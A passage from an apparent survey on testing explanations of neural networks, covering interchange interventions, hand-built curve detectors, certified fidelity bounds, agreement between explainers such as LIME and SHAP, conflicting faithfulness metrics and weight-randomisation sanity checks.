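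Geiger and colleagues did not discover this structure in a finished network. They trained it in, using a loss that penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the causal model's. They call this interchange intervention training. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, such as 4, 5 and 6 at the bottom left, to test whether the network had learned a general rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

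| Training | Correct, training images | Correct, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Swaps within the same quadrant | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| Digits exchanged in the images | 99.4 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Swaps within and between quadrants | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |

In the second row, the network follows the causal model on 99.5% of swaps between training images but on only 16.9% of swaps between test images. An interchange accuracy, like a fidelity score, applies only to the kind of inputs used to measure it.

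The gain on test images came from swaps between quadrants, probably because they put digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. Exchanging digits in the images themselves has the same effect and produces most of the gain without any intervention inside the network.

The first row shows that standard training alone gave an accuracy of 88.8% on training images. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to convolution, which keeps information close to its original place in the image. This also limits what the test can show at such an early layer. Each position there depends on only 11 × 11 pixels, so replacing a quadrant of the feature map is almost the same as pasting another digit into the image. A high score shows that the rest of the network treats the quadrants as separate inputs and follows the pointer, but not that the network has recognised the digits by that layer,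 since the score could be just as high if each quadrant contained only a digit's edges. Aligning the digits with layers closer to the head, where recognition would be more plausible, did not work.

Output accuracy and interchange accuracy can differ much more than they do here. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a non-convolutional language model, to judge how two sentences relate. Training on recombined sentences made its answers nearly perfect but left its interchange accuracy very low. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the same training to data from people with type 1 diabetes, notes that results can also depend on which part of the network is mapped to each variable.

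### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Researchers found a mechanism in the curve detectors of InceptionV1 that nobody had trained into the network. The detectors are ten channels in an early layer called 3b, each responding to curves in a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) first tested what the channels respond to. When photographs that activated one channel were rotated, its activation faded and the channel for the next orientation became active. Drawn curves could raise a channel's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

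Many of the photographs that activate channel 379 most strongly show clocks, so a label based on them might well be "clock". To rule out that the channel detects clocks, Cammarata and colleagues traced its activation back to the previous layer. Before negative values are set to zero, a channel's value is approximately a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so multiplying each activation by its weight estimates its contribution. The contributions came from curves in the image.

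To find out how the channels detect curves, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, read the weights. Layer 3a, just before 3b, has simpler curve detectors of its own. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to a detector in 3b. When the two have the same orientation, the large positive weights in this grid form the shape of the curve. The later channel therefore adds up evidence for a curve at each point along its length. (The grid is slightly simplified. The network computes this step with two successive filters, and multiplying them together ignores a ReLU in between.)

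The same kind of reading works for earlier layers. Edge filters feed detectors for short lines, which feed detectors for longer lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. At each stage, the weights for one orientation are roughly a rotated copy of those for another, so understanding one channel makes the others much easier to understand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building curve detectors from scratch. One researcher set the roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the originals. The group then showed both sets of detectors drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the artificial detectors approximated the natural ones.

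This comparison still matches activations, but it is better evidence of mechanism than a typical fidelity score because nobody adjusted the artificial weights until the activations matched. Olah's transcoder was trained to match its layer, so its accuracy was weak evidence of how the layer worked. Here the researchers had a complete account of the algorithm before they compared the results. The artificial detectors show that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, and the weights of InceptionV1 show that the network contains it. Either finding alone would be weaker evidence, because other algorithms could also detect curves and a pattern in the weights could have little effect. The account also predicts the results of new interventions. For example, setting the early detectors for one orientation to zero should weaken the later detector for that orientation the most.

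The account is incomplete, however. The artificial detectors handle colours and textures less well than the originals, so they probably match the originals less closely on photographs than on drawn curves. Olah and colleagues found many small weights whose role they don't understand, and they can't rule out that a rare second kind of pattern also activates the channels. For channel 379, one researcher sorted over 800 image patches by hand. Curves and imperfect curves made up an estimated 55% of the channel's total activation, which the group considers conservative. Some of the remaining patches contained faint curves that the researcher had missed. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the channel's activation by several standard deviations, which no one would expect from the description "curve detector".

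Cammarata and colleagues expected the work to take a week, but it took months for ten channels. Most tests of mechanism therefore rely on interventions that a computer can run thousands of times.

### How many interventions are enough

An interchange accuracy from a few thousand random swaps is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds a margin of error, and requires researchers to state which inputs and which interventions the score is about. Each trial has three steps:

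1. Draw a base image and a source image at random.
2. Draw the intervention at random. In the main experiment, the explanation is a smaller version of the network, and each of its hidden units has a probability p of taking its value from the source image.
3. Perform the swap in the network and in the explanation, and record whether they predict the same class.

The fidelity is the share of trials on which they agree. The guarantee is about the average over all the trials that this procedure could produce. If researchers fix the number of trials n in advance, the true fidelity lies within the following distance of the measured one with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

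$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 5,000 trials and a probability of 95%, the margin is 0.019. But researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which the formula does not allow for. Asiaee therefore uses margins that hold simultaneously at every point during the test. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.046 for the same 5,000 trials. A more elaborate version accounts for how much the results vary, so it needs far fewer trials when disagreements are rare. In one case, it needed 64 trials to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,141.

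Researchers may also look for failures by testing more of the interventions they suspect will go wrong. They then weight each result by how likely the original procedure was to produce that intervention, divided by how likely the new one was. This keeps the average the same, so the claim does not change.

Asiaee tested the method on a fully connected network that reads handwritten digits, with 512 units in its second hidden layer. These are the estimated fidelities of three explanations that reduce this layer to 256 units:

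| How the explanation reduces the layer | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merges units using learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeps random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With p = 0.1, all three explanations have a certified fidelity of at least 0.90, and with p = 0.5 none does. Only the choice of interventions differs between the two columns, so a certificate means almost nothing unless it states p. When p is 0.1, a swap replaces about 26 of the 256 units. The base image probably still determines most predictions, and an explanation that ignored the swap could often be right. When p is 0.5, the swap replaces about half of the units, and the rest of the network receives a mixture of two digits that no single image would produce.

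An explanation can be certified without being insightful, since even the random units pass the 0.90 threshold under mild swaps. Different explanations can also be certified for the same task. On a task for GPT-2 Small, a language model, Asiaee could certify that a three-component circuit and a 13-component circuit each recovered at least 95% of the model's preference for the right answer. Asiaee points out that the method solves an estimation problem and leaves open whether the explanation captures the causal structure.

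### When the map does the work

All of these tests depend on a map from each variable in the explanation to its location in the network. In the XOR network, the map pointed to two units. Real networks often spread information over many units, so researchers transform the activations into new coordinates, swap some of the new values, and transform the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm passes the test for almost any network that solves the task.

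In a simplified version of the argument, an absurd algorithm computes a variable V and uses it to give the right classes for a zebra classifier. Different photographs nearly always produce different activations, so a complex enough map can rewrite a photograph's activations as a value of V and a code that identifies the photograph. The intervention then combines V from the source photograph with the code from the base photograph. If the two photographs have different values of V, no real photograph has this combination, so the map can turn it back into any activations. When the algorithm predicts "zebra" for the combination, the map can supply the activations of a zebra photograph. The prediction then comes true because the answer is built into the map, whatever the network does.

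The proof makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable. Digital images meet this condition, because each pixel has a finite number of values.
- Every layer produces different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one set of activations.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
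- The network solves the task.

The second assumption may fail for convolutional networks, since pooling and ReLU discard information. But two different photographs in a test set would almost never have exactly the same feature map, so this possible failure offers little protection in practice.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem in fully connected networks and language models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

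The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training doesn't always find it. One of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested on a fully connected network stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, but every restriction rests on an assumption about how networks store information.

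| Restriction | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Swap individual units or channels | Each variable has units of its own |
| Rotate the activations first, then swap | Each variable lies along directions in the layer's activation space |
| Allow non-linear maps up to a certain size | Complex maps are more likely to do the work themselves |
| Test the map on new kinds of input | A real mechanism carries over, while a memorised match does not |

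Under the first restriction, an explanation that names individual channels of the original AlexNet would fail on the rotated version of Bau and colleagues. Allowing a rotation solves this problem but still misses variables that no set of directions captures. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such variables in trained networks.

Conclusions about where a network computes something can depend on whether the map is linear or non-linear. In one experiment, a fully connected network received four groups of numbers and had to judge whether the first two groups were equal exactly when the last two were. With a linear map, the interchange accuracy for an algorithm that checks both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the results of those checks there in a usable form. With a non-linear map, the accuracy did not drop there.

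Some evidence favours the linear map. As one of the language models learned the task with the names, the linear map's interchange accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most complex map was near 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they have no formal argument for preferring the linear map. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task. No one has a principled rule for how complex a non-linear map may be. Researchers who trained small classifiers to read information out of a network's activations faced the same question years earlier and never settled it.

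Testing the map on new inputs may be the most useful restriction, because it makes memorising harder without fixing the form of the map. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on sentences with names not seen in training, but they generalised to new sentences with familiar names. Holding back a random part of the data is therefore not enough. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that should not matter if the explanation is correct. They could be digits in new positions for the digit task, or zebras against new backgrounds for a zebra classifier.

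Concept directions in a convolutional layer already amount to a linear map. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, however, requiring the map to be linear rules out almost nothing. The head is linear, so even random directions pass the swap test if the explanation gives their weights correctly, just as they can reach a μFidelity of 1. A swap can reveal a wrong explanation at an earlier layer, where the effect of one concept may depend on the others, or when the explanation also covers how earlier layers produce the concept scores.

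## What agreement between explainers shows

An intervention can refute an explanation, but it requires a causal model and a map from that model to the network. Most people who use explainers have neither, so they run several explainers on the same prediction and see whether the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers for a prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

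An explanation seems more trustworthy when a second explainer gives the same one, especially if the two rarely make the same mistake.

### Six measures of agreement

Nearly all the data scientists thought it pointless to compare raw importances, because the numbers mean different things. LIME, for example, returns the weights of a linear model, while KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons.

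Suppose two explainers give these importances for four patterns in a zebra photograph:

| Explainer | Grass | Stripes | Legs | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The first four measures below use only the k features with the largest absolute importances. The example uses k = 3. The last two use any set of features the reader cares about, which in the example is all four features. The last column gives the results for LIME and KernelSHAP on an image classifier.

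| Measure | What it computes | Example | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both explanations include | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features in the same position | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, requiring both sign and position to match | 0.00 | 0.82 |
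| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Explanations A and B contain the same three features, but their signed rank agreement is zero. Grass ranks first in both, but it raises the zebra score in one and lowers it in the other, a difference that the overlap alone doesn't show.

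The overlap also needs to be compared with chance, because two random rankings of n features share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k. In one test, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features, where two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.71 and never less than 0.6.

For heatmaps, researchers usually correlate the two maps pixel by pixel or compute the IoU of their brightest areas. Chance agreement is harder to judge because a 7 × 7 map enlarged to the size of a photograph has thousands of pixels but is made from only 49 values, so a high correlation can more easily arise by chance. Objects also tend to be in the middle of photographs, and any two maps that are brighter in the middle will correlate. Comparing maps of different photographs would show how much of the agreement is due to this.

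### Several explainers on one network

The image classifier in the table is a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Krishna and colleagues explained its predictions for 1,449 photographs with outlined objects, using LIME and KernelSHAP to rank the outlined regions. The two explainers agreed closely by every measure.

Four gradient methods ranked single pixels instead and showed almost no agreement. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely an explanation divides the image. This is plausible because a few regions are easier to rank consistently than thousands of pixels. But LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related, which could explain their agreement too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Averaging the gradient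 maps over the same regions before comparing them would help separate them.

### Why explainers disagree although each fits the network

In 2022, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that many popular explainers solve the same kind of problem. Each looks for a simple function g, usually a linear one, that approximates the network f near an input x:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

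The random variable ξ determines which altered versions of x count as near, and the loss ℓ determines what g should match. The explainers differ in these two choices:

| Explainer | Altered inputs | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny changes in any direction | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
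| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random parts removed, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random parts removed, with weights that yield Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One part removed at a time | Changes in output |

A head with two channels is enough to show the effect. Suppose its class score is 4 × min(a, 1) + b, so raising channel a above 1 doesn't change the score, and a photograph gives a = 2 and b = 1. The slopes at that point are 0 for a and 1 for b, so by the gradient, only b has any importance. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes as both channels grow from zero to these values. The slope for a is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, while the slope for b is always 1, so the averages are 2 for a and 1 for b. Multiplying them by the channel values gives contributions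 of 4 for a and 1 for b.

The two explanations rank the channels in opposite orders. Written as linear functions, they are 4 + b and 2a + b, and each predicts the score well for different inputs:

| a, b | Network | Gradient: 4 + b | Integrated Gradients: 2a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9, 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The gradient correctly shows that a small change in a has no effect, and Integrated Gradients correctly shows that removing a causes a 4-point drop. The two results conflict only if someone reads both as general measures of which channel is "important". In a related result that they call a no-free-lunch theorem, Han and colleagues prove that no explainer of this kind can fit the network best in every neighbourhood.

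We can predict from their table which explainers should agree. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input in the same way, match the same quantity, and differ only in their weights. Gradient and SmoothGrad should also agree, as should Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. In a fully connected network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that each of these two gradient pairs agreed strongly, while pairs that mixed the two kinds of neighbourhood disagreed. On the ResNet-18, even the related gradient methods disagreed, so the choice of neighbourhood can't fully explain agreement between explainers for pixels.

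Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion tie at the last layer of a network like ResNet-50 because the neighbourhood makes no difference when the head is linear. Their agreement there is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right.

### One explainer on several networks

When two explainers make the same kind of claim about one network and contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But one explainer can correctly give different explanations for two networks, because the networks may rely on different evidence.

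In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared six convolutional networks that predict how real an AI-generated picture looks to people. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained ten small heads per network on ratings of 1,367 pictures by 25 participants. The heads differed in their random starting weights and in how the pictures were split into training and test sets. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, with LIME, and by masking small squares of pixels and recording the change in the predicted rating.

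The first two columns of figures below give the average correlation between heatmaps from the ten versions of each network. The last gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of authenticity after subtracting what ratings of image quality can explain. (Barlow Twins is a ResNet-50 that learned its features without labels.)

| Network | Grad-CAM maps | LIME maps | Authenticity beyond quality |
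|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The maps were stable within each network, partly because only the head changed, but they varied between networks. Grad-CAM maps from different networks had low to moderate correlations, and the two VGG networks were distinct from the other four. LIME maps agreed less. With pixel masking, the correlations were near zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19.

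Grad-CAM's maps agree more, but this doesn't show that Grad-CAM describes these networks better. Grad-CAM enlarges its maps from a coarse grid, which smooths them. Re Depaolini and Hasson also averaged the Grad-CAM maps over ten versions of each network but could mask pixels for only one version, so the masking maps contain more noise.

The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps were as stable as any other network's, and under pixel masking and LIME the two networks agreed with each other more than any other pair did. But their predictions followed image quality and contained almost nothing specific to authenticity. The maps may describe the VGG networks correctly, but a psychologist who took their agreement as evidence of what makes a picture look real to people would be misled.

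Stability wasn't a sign of accurate predictions either. Pictures with more consistent heatmaps did not have reliably smaller prediction errors.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also compared two explainers on a single model, the average of all 60 trained versions. LIME's linear surrogates matched this model's outputs on altered pictures fairly well, explaining 60 to 70% of the variance, but LIME's maps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the maps from pixel masking.

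Agreement between explanations of different networks can be informative about the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated tabular data with known relations and trained many models of nearly equal accuracy on it. When SHAP or LIME gave similar explanations across these models, the explanations tended to match the true relations more closely, especially in the relative strength of the features. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. Correlated features were the main reason explanations did not match the true relations.

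If every zebra in the photographs stands on savannah, a network that relies on grass can be as accurate as one that relies on stripes. If a hundred accurate networks all rely on stripes, the photographs probably offer no good alternative. This inference depends on the explainer being right about each network. An explainer that always highlights high-contrast edges would highlight stripes for all hundred networks, including any that relied on grass.

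### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two explainers are each correct 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a classifier relies on grass. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They agree in 58% of cases and are right in 49/58 = 84% of those. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

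| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

As two explainers' errors become more alike, the explainers agree more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. A high rate of agreement could therefore come from two accurate explainers or from two that share a flaw.

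If three independent explainers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are right in 93% of the cases where they all agree. Agreement raises the chance of a correct answer only if each explainer is right more than half the time. Two independent explainers that are each right 40% of the time are right in 31% of the cases where they agree.

Agreement between explainers that err independently is more convincing when their answers are more detailed. For example, two explainers might each be right 70% of the time about which of ten channels matters most. If they err independently and choose evenly among the nine wrong channels, they will seldom pick the same wrong one, so they are right 98% of the time when they agree. If they share all their errors, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree.

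All of this requires knowing how the explainers' errors are related. Nobody knows the right answers for a real network, so the best available evidence is usually how the explainers work.

### Explainers with the same blind spot

In 2020, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested eight explainers, including Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods start from a class score and pass "relevance" backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. They replace the ordinary gradient with their own rules, many of which keep only positive contributions. All of them except DeepLIFT had the same flaw, which was that their maps hardly depended on the weights of the later layers.

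Passing relevance back through a layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix. If the rule keeps only positive contributions, every entry of that matrix is zero or positive. The columns of a product of many such matrices are usually nearly proportional to each other, so relevance from the later layers affects only the overall brightness of the map, not its pattern.

In an example with two channels, relevance starts at (1, 0) for the class zebra and (0, 1) for horse, then passes back through three identical layers. The positive rule uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), while the gradient uses the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

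| Layers passed | Positive rule, zebra | Positive rule, horse | Gradient, zebra | Gradient, horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | (5, −4) | (−4, 5) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | (14, −13) | (−13, 14) |

After three layers, the positive rule divides the relevance 52 to 48 for zebra and 48 to 52 for horse, so the two heatmaps would look the same. The gradient still separates the classes because negative entries preserve the difference between them. A convolutional layer is also a matrix multiplication, with the filter weights repeated at every position, and a deep classifier has many more than three layers.

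Such a map keeps only what comes from the early layers, which respond mostly to edges and textures. Several of these methods can therefore outline the same zebra, and the outlines look convincing because the zebra's edges are in the image. This agreement is close to the case in the last row of the table of shared errors. Replacing the later layers' weights with random numbers, a check known as layer randomisation, would reveal the flaw, while adding another method from the same family would only produce more agreement.

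### Training a network until its explainers agree

Developers can also raise agreement by changing the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) added a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The term combines the correlation between the two methods' raw importances with the correlation between their ranks, and a weight λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy.

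The networks were small, fully connected and trained on tabular data. On California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87 to 96% for new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56 to 79%, although the loss included neither method. On an electricity data set, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

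The other explainers probably gain because the penalty makes the network more nearly linear. The penalty is small when the slope at an input equals the average slope on the way to it, and making the network more linear is an easy way to achieve this. Explainers that use different neighbourhoods then fit much the same function. In the example with two channels, the explainers disagreed because of the bend where channel a stops mattering, and they would agree on a network without it.

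The new agreement could be real, since a linear explanation may well fit the retrained network better. But it describes the retrained network, so it can't settle a dispute about the original. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't make a model more interpretable by itself, but does make the choice of explainer matter less.

Their result also suggests that explainers may agree more on one network than on another simply because the first is closer to linear. Krishna and colleagues saw a hint of this in tabular data, where explainers disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression, which is linear apart from its final step.

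### Agreement as a grade and agreement as evidence

Some researchers have judged a new explainer to be better when its rankings agree more closely with those of established ones. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, argue against this. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on text classifiers, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of features two rankings put in the same order. The average was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for a Transformer. Without ties, this means two explainers ordered about 71% and 55% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

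Neely and colleagues reject the idea that agreement measures quality, which would imply that at most one of these explainers could be close to the ideal for the Transformer. A ranking of inputs captures only a small part of what a network does, so many different rankings may be equally faithful. Grading by agreement would penalise all but one of them, as well as any explainer that corrected an error common to the established methods. Neely and colleagues recommend rank correlation as a test only when the true ranking is known.

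Neely and colleagues still find agreement useful for studying the explainers themselves. The two versions of SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but the average correlation between them was only 0.28. They conclude that the two versions shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, but not that either is wrong.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, take a more favourable view. Their software displays attributions from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME next to rules extracted from the same model, a random forest trained on tabular data. When the attributions and rules all agree, they count this as evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of one technique. They add that agreement doesn't show that the model is correct, fair or causally valid.

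In one of their examples, a model of credit risk, the three attribution methods and the rules agreed that savings below 100 German marks pushed the prediction towards "bad risk". For "other installment plans", the three attribution methods agreed with each other, but the rules pointed in the opposite direction. The three-to-one majority doesn't settle which is right, because the attribution methods are far from independent. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, and LIME solves nearly the same problem as KernelSHAP. The display of the rules can also mislead, because it counts how many rules use a feature, regardless of how many cases each rule applies to. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues recommend caution about "other installment plans", which seems right. They judged agreement by eye, so the examples don't show how often it would have been misleading.

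The two positions are compatible, because Neely and colleagues object to ranking explainers by agreement, while Kathirgamanathan and colleagues use agreement to support a particular claim about a model. The arithmetic supports the second use to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons, so three heatmaps of a convolutional layer from related gradient methods should count as little more than one. The case for InceptionV1's curve detectors is stronger because it combines tests on drawn curves, the weights between layers and a hand-built version of the detectors. Misleading test images could distort the test results but would not change the weights.

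### Whether fidelity metrics agree with each other

Few people use fidelity metrics to choose between explainers that disagree. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 practitioners who had met such disagreements how they resolved them. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as favouring a particular method. About a third had no answer, and only two mentioned metrics such as fidelity.

Like explainers, fidelity metrics can disagree with one another. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues tested several fidelity metrics for saliency maps on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using methods from psychometrics for checking whether a test is reliable. If the metrics all measure fidelity, they should give related scores to the same heatmaps, and each should rank the explainers similarly from one image to the next. Both kinds of reliability were low. A ranking of explainers could therefore depend on which metric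 and which images the researchers used.

Low reliability can come from noise, which more images would average out, or from metrics that measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the second cause exists even without any noise. They compare infidelity with two other common criteria:

- Sufficiency is the drop in the class score when only the top-ranked features remain. A low value is good.
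- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class score when the top-ranked features are missing. A high value is good.

The proof is an example with four features, which could be four channels. The score is 20 when all four are present, and removing only one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity uses these single removals, while the other two criteria use the top two features of each explanation.

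| Explanation | Importances of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Y | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Z | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

X, Y and Z each do best on a different criterion, shown in bold. X gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But feature 1 contributes mainly in combination with features 3 and 4, so features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of just 1. Features 2 and 3 alone produce 7, which gives Y the best sufficiency. Z has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which lowers the score to 1.

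Such combined effects can't occur in a linear head. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, sufficiency and comprehensiveness therefore rank explanations identically, and so do deletion and insertion curves, if the comparison uses class scores and groups of equal size. Infidelity can still give a different order because it also depends on the sizes of the importances.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement, because measuring it requires deciding which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They hold that these decisions must be justified by what the explanation claims and how people will use it, since even a reliable metric can test the wrong claim.

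These decisions closely resemble the choices of neighbourhood and loss that distinguish the explainers, so an explainer tends to score better on a metric that reflects similar choices. For the head with two channels, a metric that lowers channel a from 2 to 1.9 gives an error of 0 for the gradient and 0.2 for Integrated Gradients. A metric that sets channel a to zero gives errors of 4 and 0, respectively. Someone who wants to know whether a slightly darker photograph would change the score needs the first metric, while a developer who plans to delete channels needs the second.

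## Tests that measure what fidelity misses

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image without using a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looks strikingly similar to the heatmaps of several popular explainers. A heatmap can therefore look convincing without depending on the network it is supposed to explain, and fidelity metrics disagree too often to detect this reliably. A more direct check is to damage the network and see whether the heatmap changes.

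### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues compute a heatmap for the trained network, then replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, compute the heatmap again and measure how similar it is to the original. They then randomise the next layer down too, and so on until the whole network is random. In separate runs, they randomise a single layer and keep the trained weights in the others. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change when the weights are randomised.

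On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the heatmaps of the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when weights were randomized. The heatmaps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation heatmap by Grad-CAM's.

For Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the verdict depends on whether the comparison includes signs. Without signs, the heatmaps stayed similar to the originals after many layers were random. With signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An invented example with four pixels shows why:

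| Pixel value | Slope, trained | Product | Slope, random | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −2.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | −0.9 | −5.4 |
| 12 | −0.8 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −13.2 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of products is 1 for the absolute values but only 0.2 when the signs are kept. The large pixel values dominate the products whatever the slopes are, so the heatmap mostly shows the image.

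Convolution can also produce outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a plain region, the nine neighbouring positions are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active and the gradient differs. Even a random filter therefore outlines the objects in a photograph.

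In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the training labels rather than altering the weights. The network memorises the random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but does no better than chance on new ones. For such a network, Guided Backpropagation still assigns positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the output.

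### Noise passes the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation should depend on the weights but object to ranking explainers by how much their heatmaps change. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps A and B is SSIM, which contains the factor

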